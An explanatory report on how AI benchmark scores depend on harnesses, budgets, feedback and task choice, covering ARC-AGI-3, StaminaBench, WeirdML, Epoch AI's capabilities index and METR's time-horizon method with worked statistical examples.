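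That objection is weak against the Provider Adapter, which preserves and condenses the model's own thinking and contains no strategy for the games. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Provider Adapter is the fairer choice for comparing models with people or predicting how a product will perform. It is less suitable for comparing companies, because each company's memory features affect the result and outsiders can't read the reasoning that the model carries over. The Standard harness treats every model alike, but it handicaps a model trained to reason privately more than one that writes its reasoning into its replies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

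ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its own harness, more than three times the model's official score. Self-reported scores like this need caution because ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human play.

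### Results since October 2026

The newest result was achieved on a much tighter budget. In ARC Prize's Kaggle competition, a system has nine hours to complete the entire hidden set on one graphics processor, without internet access, and must use a model with public weights. A small model that plays by writing and running Python won the first milestone prize, for entries up to the end of June, with a score of 1.21 (ARC Prize, 2026). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 for a system whose harness finds the objects, symmetries and possible routes in each frame before the model receives it. The harness presents calculated relations as facts and each object's likely role as a guess for the model to test with one action.

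Banwait argues that reading the grid is a bigger obstacle for models than planning. In a test on the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image and 6 when it could also run code. People need about 10. With only one trial per condition, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

The 13.7-fold improvement over the prize winner doesn't show the effect of the harness alone, because Banwait's comparison lists a newer model for the new system. Reading the grid can't be the only obstacle. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol each frame as text both with and without better memory, and the better memory alone nearly tripled the score.

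At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) still listed the two September scores as Astra's results. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Astra on several other benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, so a current model may be able to score higher than 62.7% in the Standard harness.

### Coding over 100 turns

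Harness effects are also large in ordinary programming. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a small web server and then revise it over 100 turns, each combining five changes such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. After each turn, the benchmark sends requests to the server and checks the replies. A run ends at the first turn the agent can't get right, and the score is the number of turns passed. The study paired seven open models with six harnesses and ran each pairing on the same 20 sequences of changes.

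Without retries, the best pairing of model and harness averaged 6.2 turns. With two retries per turn and a report of the failed tests, Z.ai's GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns in the harness OpenCode but 15.1 in Mini-SWE, a simpler harness whose only tool is a command line. Among the stronger models, a model's average in its best harness was up to 6 times its average in its worst. The ranking of models also changed with the harness. GLM-5 led in OpenCode, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B led in Mini-SWE, although Qwen's lead could be due to chance.

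The scoring rule magnifies differences in reliability. If an agent has the same chance of passing every turn, an average of 15.1 turns corresponds to a chance of about 93.8% per turn, and an average of 57.0 to about 98.8%, allowing for the limit of 101 turns including the first build. A difference of five percentage points per turn can therefore produce a nearly fourfold difference in score. The difference in score is still the one that matters to someone who relies on an agent through a long project.

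Some harnesses caused failures unrelated to programming. OpenHands stops with an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and the error made every later request in that session fail. In the experiments with up to ten retries, this ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs. OpenCode raised an error when a model tried to use a tool during compaction, which ended 8 of the 20 runs with NVIDIA's Nemotron Super. A score that includes such runs is accurate for that combination of model and harness, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability to program.

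Both Qwen models did significantly worse in QwenCode, the harness from their own developer, Alibaba, than in OpenCode. OpenAI's finding about its own settings therefore doesn't support a general rule that models do best in their provider's harness.

The content of the feedback mattered more than the harness. GLM-5 in OpenCode averaged 4.5 turns with no retries, 10.7 when it could retry but learned only that some tests had failed, and 57.0 when it also saw the details of each failure. Most of the gain over no retries came from those details. Sobal and colleagues report that returning test feedback improved scores up to 12-fold, but their figures for Qwen3.5-122B, 39.4 turns with detailed feedback and 2.8 with only a failure notice, show a 14-fold improvement.

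### Larger token budgets and more submissions

A model that fails under a small budget may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens. To find out which, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute. All runs used the same harness, with compaction and up to 999 submissions per run. Models received either feedback on whether each submission was correct or only confirmation that it had been saved, and made five runs per task in each condition. A separate model ended a run after three consecutive submissions with essentially the same answer.

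The table gives average gains in percentage points. The first gain is from the usual budget to the larger one, and the other two are from the first submission to the best result in the run.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmission, no feedback | Gain from resubmission, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
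| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, a model kept searching when it was told its answer was wrong. Without that feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Scores on the programming benchmarks rose little with more tokens because the usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

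The gains from resubmitting without feedback were measured by counting any correct submission in the run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, most scores fell, particularly on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

How a budget is divided also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 60.6% of the questions and the one long run solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath the averages were almost equal, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Newer models generally gained less from the split, which suggests they make better use of a long run.

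### Why a good first attempt leaves less to gain

On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmission, though with six models this is only a rough pattern. SWE-Bench Pro showed no trend, and on HealthBench newer models gained somewhat more. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that where gains shrank, it was because newer models solve more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves fewer to solve on later ones.

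Suppose an older model solves 40 of 100 tasks at first and 24 of the other 60 after feedback, while a newer model solves 80 at first and 10 of the other 20. The gain falls from 24 points to 10, even though the newer model fixes 50% of its initial failures and the older one fixes 40%. The newer model could gain at most 20 points.

The share of failures repaired is a better measure than the raw gain, but it is also biased, because the 20 tasks the newer model failed are probably harder than most of the 60 the older one failed. A fair test of how well the models use feedback would compare them on tasks that both failed at the first attempt.

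Newer models can gain less from resubmission without getting less from a large budget overall. In the same study, they usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently. An evaluation with a small fixed budget can miss much of that progress.

### What makes two scores comparable

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models under the same protocol. Together with the cases above, this gives a fairly specific list of what a report needs to state:

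- The exact model version, its reasoning effort and the date of the run. Effort alone moved Astra from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness.
- The harness and its version, with the prompt, the tools, the form in which the model sees the task, and what happens to old messages and private reasoning.
- What the model learns after a failure, how many times it may try again and whether a restart counts against it.
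- What ends a run, and how the evaluators treat crashes and interrupted connections.
- The limit on tokens, time, actions or money, and how much of it the model used. A token limit should specify whether it includes input and private reasoning.
- The task set, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether the score comes from the first, last or best attempt.

*TensorBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, defines an agent as a published harness paired with a model, and it lists the harness versions, model identifiers and run dates. Each agent has two hours per task, with no output cap beyond the harness's defaults, except in one configuration that the paper describes separately. Under this time limit, a model on slow servers can produce fewer tokens than the same model on fast ones.

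The surest way to compare two models whose published scores differ in any of these respects is to run both again in one harness with one budget, but this is expensive. A single run of Astra on the semi-private games cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Sobal and colleagues estimated that testing GPT-5.5 in one harness would cost about $22,700, so they left closed models out of their comparison.

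## What a rising score says about the pace of progress

WeirdML has a longer and more uniform record than most iterative benchmarks because its developer, Håvard Tveit Ihle, went back and tested nearly all the leading models released since mid-2023 under the same rules. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, includes the results in its Benchmarking Hub. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lists ten successive record holders, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

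OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini passed 35% in September 2024. By the summer of 2025, the best model scored between 55% and 60%, according to *WeirdML*. Early in 2026, Ihle reported a score of 79.3% for GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, reached 84.9%. The best score therefore rose by 25 to 30 points in about nine months.

These figures all come from the benchmark's second version. A chart that joined them to the first version's best score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 51%, would show very little progress up to the summer of 2025, because the second version is harder. The second version has also changed, from 19 tasks in Ihle's 2025 cost analysis to 17 in the current average, so scores quoted in 2025 may not match the current ones exactly.

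WeirdML's 95% confidence intervals reflect only the variation between runs on the same tasks, not the effect of which 17 tasks were chosen. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a different set of 17 similar tasks would typically shift its average by about 5 points. Much of that shift cancels out when comparing two models on the same tasks, but it matters for any claim about machine-learning work in general.

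### The falling cost of a given score

A chart of record scores doesn't show what each result cost. In *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025), Ihle tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach each score from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps, from June 2023 to the summer of 2025. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, counting all five submissions, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for about $0.0014. Ihle estimates that the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months.

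The estimated halving time depends on how one fits the line. It is 2.37 months if the regression treats all the scatter as error in the cost, 1.67 months if it treats it all as error in the date, and 1.99 months if it allows for both. The headline figure comes from the last of these. Ihle repeated the analysis on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises with about a year of data, and got halving times between 1.03 and 2.43 months. The five-point marks are also far from independent, since one cheap new model can lower the cost of several at once.

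Another weakness is that Ihle ran the models in 2025 and applied those prices back to each model's release date. The fall from $0.60 with GPT-4 to $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 is almost nine halvings. Dating the low price to Llama 3.3's release in December 2024, 18 months after GPT-4, gives about 2.1 months per halving. If that price was only available in June 2025, when Ihle ran most of the models, the figure is 2.7 months. Ihle expects the overall effect to be small because open models, whose prices change most, had little influence on the data before 2025.

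The best result has become more expensive to obtain. According to *Agentic WeirdML*, GPT-5.5's runs cost about $2.60 per task, more than four times as much as GPT-4's. The rise in the top score therefore partly reflects higher spending per task.

### Steady progress that looks like a boom and a slowdown

The shape of a score curve can mislead even when every point on it is accurate. Suppose that the ability of the best model rises by one equal step every six months, and that the score is a logistic function of ability:

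score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model scores 50%. The table shows scores on two benchmarks, one two steps harder than the other.

| Months | Score on the easier benchmark | Gain since the last model | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – | 1% |
| 6 | 12% | 7 points | 2% |
| 12 | 27% | 15 points | 5% |
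| 18 | 50% | 23 points | 12% |
| 24 | 73% | 23 points | 27% |
| 30 | 88% | 15 points | 50% |
| 36 | 95% | 7 points | 73% |

After 18 months, progress on the easier benchmark seems to be speeding up. After 36 months, it seems to be slowing to a stop, while the harder benchmark has just had its fastest year. Yet ability rose at the same rate throughout. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to more than 60% in half a year. That rise crossed the steep middle of whatever curve relates its scores to ability, so the points gained are a poor guide to how much faster models improved.

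If the score is logistic, converting each score p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), recovers the equal steps. On the easier benchmark this gives −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. But the conversion requires the true floor and ceiling, and WeirdML's floor differs between tasks while its ceiling is unknown. If the highest achievable average is 100%, the rise from GPT-5.3's 79.3% to GPT-5.5's 84.9% is 0.38 units of log-odds. If it is 92.3%, the average of the best scores any model has reached on each task, the same rise is 0.63 units, almost two thirds larger.

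### Scores without natural units

The logistic curve is also an assumption, and the true relation between score and ability could have almost any rising shape. Lizka, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (February 2026) that most benchmark scores therefore can't be used to calculate the pace of progress. The scores have no natural units. Benchmark designers choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, and those choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

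Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which has about 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more than its predecessor, its score rises by about 20 percentage points. The model may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems. Both cases produce the same score, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

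According to Lizka, such scores can still be used to rank models loosely and to record milestones, such as the first time a model solves a certain kind of problem. They can't show that progress is slowing, that models are more than halfway to superhuman coding, or that they are on course to reach 80% by the end of the year. Even the ranking is imperfect, because some models solve more of FrontierMath's hardest problems than their rivals but fewer of the easier ones. Lizka is more comfortable with measures in units that are used outside the test, such as an agent's profits or the working time of the tasks it can complete. EdgeBench's learning speed isn't such a measure, because it counts points gained in two hours.

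The argument is convincing for a single slope on a single benchmark, but how badly the units distort a trend will vary. A designer can check by recalculating the trend with different subsets of the tasks. If an apparent speed-up disappears when a few tasks are left out, it probably reflects the choice of tasks.

A trend that has been straight so far may still predict scores well for a while, even on a warped scale. But in the example above, a straight line through the easier benchmark's scores at 12, 18 and 24 months predicts 96% at 30 months, when the true figure is 88%, and an impossible 119% at 36 months. Even a correct prediction of the next score wouldn't show how much more the model could do.

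Another commenter suggested comparing models with people, for instance by the percentage of people a model outperforms on an important task. Percentiles have a clear meaning, but they measure rank, so moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile may take a much smaller gain in skill than moving from the 89th to the 99th. A test that predicts job performance in people may also fail to predict it for a model, which can have a very different mix of strengths.

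Ihle replied with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each benchmark becomes a set of contests between every pair of models. The higher score wins each contest, and the results determine the models' ratings. A 100-point lead always corresponds to about a 64% chance of winning a contest. Ihle acknowledges that the method needs many benchmarks because it ignores the size of each win. A model that beats its rival by one point on every benchmark gets the same credit as one that wins by 40. Elo ratings have a consistent unit, but that unit measures the odds of outscoring other models on a particular collection of tests, so ten times the odds doesn't mean ten times the ability at mathematics.

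### Measuring progress in months or dollars

The order of the scores is enough to answer some questions about pace. Ihle measures how far open models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail closed ones by counting the months from when a closed model first passes a given threshold until an open model passes it. Stretching or compressing the score scale wouldn't change this lag, as long as the models stayed in the same order and the threshold moved with the scale.

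*Is the gap between open and closed models growing* (2025) used this kind of comparison and found that open models had still not matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML 11 months after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek-R1 came close only four months after o1-preview, but later open models had improved little on its score. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they depend on so few leading models.

The cost estimate also uses a fixed score and compares the dollars needed to reach it. Both methods depend on which models someone has tested. If an untested open model had passed the mark earlier, the measured gap would be too long, so Ihle discards a data point when this seems likely to have changed the gap significantly. Both methods show how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheaper or more widely available, but not how fast the best models are improving.

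### A benchmark as a sensor

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor* (May 2026), compare a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range. Very weak models fail every task and very strong ones pass every task, so the benchmark can't separate models at either extreme. Between the extremes, a score measures ability with an error bar whose size depends on where in the range the model lies.

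For a benchmark of N equally hard pass/fail tasks, let p be the model's chance of passing each task, and assume it follows a logistic curve with slope a, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

- The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p) / N).
- A small rise in ability raises the score at a rate of a · p(1 − p).

Dividing the standard error by this rate converts it into units of ability:

standard error of ability ≈ 1 / (a · √(N · p(1 − p)))

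The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so the estimate of ability is most precise there. As p approaches 0 or 1, the product approaches zero and the error grows without limit. The table shows the results for 100 tasks and a slope of 1. The last column assumes that ability rises by one unit every six months, as in the earlier example.

| Expected score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability | Equivalent in months of progress |
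|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 1.01 | 6.0 |

The errors are the same for scores of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. As a score approaches 100%, it becomes more precise, but the estimate of ability becomes less precise. A reader who looks only at the error bars on the scores would therefore trust the 99% result most. A perfect score leaves ability even more uncertain, because a model with a 97% chance of passing each task would pass all 100 about once in 20 attempts, while a far stronger model would nearly always do so.

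A benchmark's tasks determine the range of ability it can measure. A benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult questions measures ability precisely, but only over a narrow range. Spreading the same number of questions from very easy to very hard covers a wider range, but is less precise because there are fewer questions at each level. Adding questions at every level improves precision across the whole range.

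*A benchmark is a sensor* also gives an example based on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A hypothetical score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, would put a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. Ihle and Bynke warn that these figures assume scores are equally noisy at every level, when noise is usually lower near the ends of the scale. If the noise shrinks there as it does for pass/fail counts, the error at 95% is only about 1.7 points, which is still more than twice the error at 50%.

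Ai2, an AI research institute, applies a related idea to choosing benchmarks for model development. It compares a benchmark's signal (its ability to separate better models from worse ones) with its noise (the random variation in scores between training steps). A benchmark that shows a large gap between models can still be useless if its scores vary randomly by as much.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. FrontierMath's Tier 4 became saturated quickly. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and went on to solve the last one that no AI had solved.

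WeirdML seems to be getting close to its ceiling, since GPT-5.5 was only 7.4 points below the average of the best results on each task. A future model may beat some of those results, so that average isn't a true ceiling, but small gains near the top will still be hard to interpret. A new benchmark can separate models again, but designers have to spend more on each one as models improve. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker considers the rising expense acceptable as long as people care enough about the answers.

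### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to follow progress for longer than any one benchmark lasts. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives its coverage as 59 benchmarks, including WeirdML, and 264 models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

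To see how the joining works, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one, so its capability is one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and two units below the second's. The two benchmarks are therefore three units apart in difficulty. Model W took only the easier benchmark and scored 27%, which places it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y took only the harder one and scored 50%, which places it at that benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore four units above W, even though they share no benchmark.

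Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where they are most informative about capability. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

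This rate of progress would raise scores much faster on ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, than on WeirdML. The two have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14.5 points a year, that is about 11 months for ARC-AGI and two years and five months for WeirdML.

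The formula gives a reasonable but imperfect prediction for WeirdML. A table from Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3, which implies a WeirdML score of about 71%. Its best WeirdML score was 76.4%, which by itself implies a table score of about 160. The table's interval for Opus 4.7 runs from 153.5 to 163.9, so the two results are compatible. The interval is also wide compared with the annual rise. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier, is 0.8 points lower, a difference far too small to indicate a change of pace.

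Joining the benchmarks requires several assumptions:

- One number is enough to describe a model's capability. A model that is strong in coding and weak in general knowledge can get a different index value depending on which benchmarks it took.
- Every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and steepness.
- A benchmark's difficulty stays constant. If its answers enter the training data, newer models find it easier, and the index treats this as greater capability.
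- Scores from different sources are comparable. Ihle notes that few benchmarks combine good coverage of open and closed models, a long history and directly comparable results.

Epoch AI writes in its *FAQ* that the scale is arbitrary and that a slope means nothing in absolute terms, but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. Its position conflicts most directly with Lizka's on this last point. Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only if the logistic curve is right. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, which could create or remove a small change in slope.

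A 90% increase in pace is much harder to explain in this way, though the mix of benchmarks could still account for part of it. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which helps most in mathematics and coding. If benchmark designers added many tests of those subjects at the same time, the index would have given more weight to what the new models did best.

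### Whether agreement is independent evidence

When many benchmarks rise together, it is tempting to count each as a separate confirmation. They would be if their errors were independent. If the errors of n benchmarks all have a correlation of r with one another, however, averaging them is only as precise as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, that is the equivalent of 3. With 59 it is 3.2, and no number of further benchmarks could raise it above 3.3. Lizka makes a similar guess without the formula, suggesting that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to about three data points.

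Nobody has measured the correlation for trends in AI, but it is probably well above zero. The benchmarks test many of the same models, so a developer's decision to focus on coding affects many scores at once. Designers also tend to pick tasks that current models fail but the next ones might solve, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero attracts little interest. New benchmarks may therefore show rapid early gains regardless of the underlying pace of progress.

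The index's own list shows some of the overlap. Six of the 13 evaluations that Epoch AI runs itself test mathematics. Four of these are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, and the other two are MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems. Averaging would not remove an error common to such tests.

Agreement between benchmarks still rules out some explanations, such as a score rising only because one benchmark's answers have leaked, which shouldn't raise scores on unrelated benchmarks. It is also strong evidence that models are improving, because it is hard to see how shared errors alone could make them look better on so many different tasks. It is weaker evidence of how fast they are improving, since a common bias in how designers choose tasks could steepen every curve.

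Measures with different units provide a better check, but they can also overlap. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Both measures are based on how well largely the same models perform on tasks with checkable answers, many of them in software.

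## Converting scores into the length of human tasks

METR's time horizon expresses a model's performance as the working time of a skilled person instead of benchmark points. A model's 50% time horizon is how long an expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This answers part of Lizka's objection to benchmark scores, because people who have never seen the benchmark can understand two hours of work. It also adds a source of error, because someone has to find out how long each task takes an expert.

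### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their 170 tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from one-second decisions to 30-hour projects. In one of the shortest, which takes a person 3 seconds, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

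The method has five steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours combine to two hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human timing.
2. The model, in a harness, makes about eight runs on each task, and a program scores each run. Where the scores are graded, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.
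3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. METR repeats this for each leading model, plots the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

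The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the human time for that task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is 1/2.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's index, but it bases the difficulty of each task on how long it takes humans. Epoch AI instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' own scores.

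Agents in these tasks get much of their feedback from the programs they choose to run, and better use of that feedback seems to be one reason horizons have grown. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by o1. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. The comparison is loose because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

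### A fit with four tasks

Suppose an agent makes eight runs on each of four tasks.

| Human time | Runs passed | Pass rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 of 8 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 8 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 8 | 38% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 8 | 13% | 13% |

The best fit has a horizon of 2 hours and a β of about 0.9. None of the tasks takes 2 hours, but the results are symmetrical around that length, which is the midpoint between 1 hour and 4 hours on a logarithmic scale.

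Setting p to 0.8 in the same formula gives the 80% horizon, t = h × 4^(−1/β), which here is about 26 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two kinds of horizon had almost the same doubling time, 204 and 207 days.

For the last step, suppose a model released 18 months later has a horizon of 16 hours. Going from 2 hours to 16 takes three doublings, so the doubling time is six months.

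### The published doubling times

The 2025 paper covers models from GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, to OpenAI's o3, which reached about 110 minutes in spring 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. The table gives doubling times from the old and new task sets, with 95% intervals where METR reported them. The most recent model tested on the new tasks is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

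| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The 89-day figure is close to EdgeBench's three months, but the underlying quantities are measured in different units, so the similarity means little.

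The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR changed the tasks. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimate also depends on which models are included. From GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 150 days. The fitted line gives 131 days because it also includes the models in between.

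METR changed its harness at the same time. On identical tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old harness to 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old harness, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to the switch. But METR attributes most of the overall change in the horizons to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

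In March 2026, METR corrected another error, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The error was in the regularization, a penalty that discourages steep curves, and it had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. Too strong a penalty would have this effect because it makes the curve too flat, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The doubling times in the table predate the correction. Lowering the latest horizon by 20% would remove about a third of a doubling out of 6.5, so the doubling time of 131 days would become about 138.

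Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. If the one-hour tasks are unusually easy for language models, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole line up without changing its slope.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

After the March 2026 correction, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest ones available.

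The four-task example shows how quickly the estimate becomes unstable. The table gives the fitted horizon for different numbers of passes out of eight.

| Passes on the 15-minute, 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3, 1 | 2 hours |
| 7, 5, 3, 2 | 2.5 hours |
| 8, 8, 7, 5 | 22 hours |
| 8, 8, 7, 6 | 39 hours |
| 8, 8, 7, 7 | About 130 hours |

One more success on the longest task adds half an hour to the weaker agent's horizon and 17 hours to the stronger agent's. A second extra success adds about 90 more hours for the stronger agent. That agent passes more than half its runs even on the longest task, so its 50% point lies beyond all the data and depends on how steeply the curve is falling where the data end.

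METR's real task set is much larger but has the same weakness. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving such models out when fitting the trend. This keeps extreme values out of the fit, but it can make growth look slower than it is, because the rule removes the high estimates and keeps the low ones among recent models near the limit.

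Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. Cotra also does not take the 12 hours literally, but she treats the result as evidence that her forecasts were too conservative. In January she had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Both positions are reasonable, since even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, would match the best model from two months earlier.

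### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR has since tried to extend the range with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did noticeably worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding.

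*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is between the January estimates for models since 2024 and since 2023.

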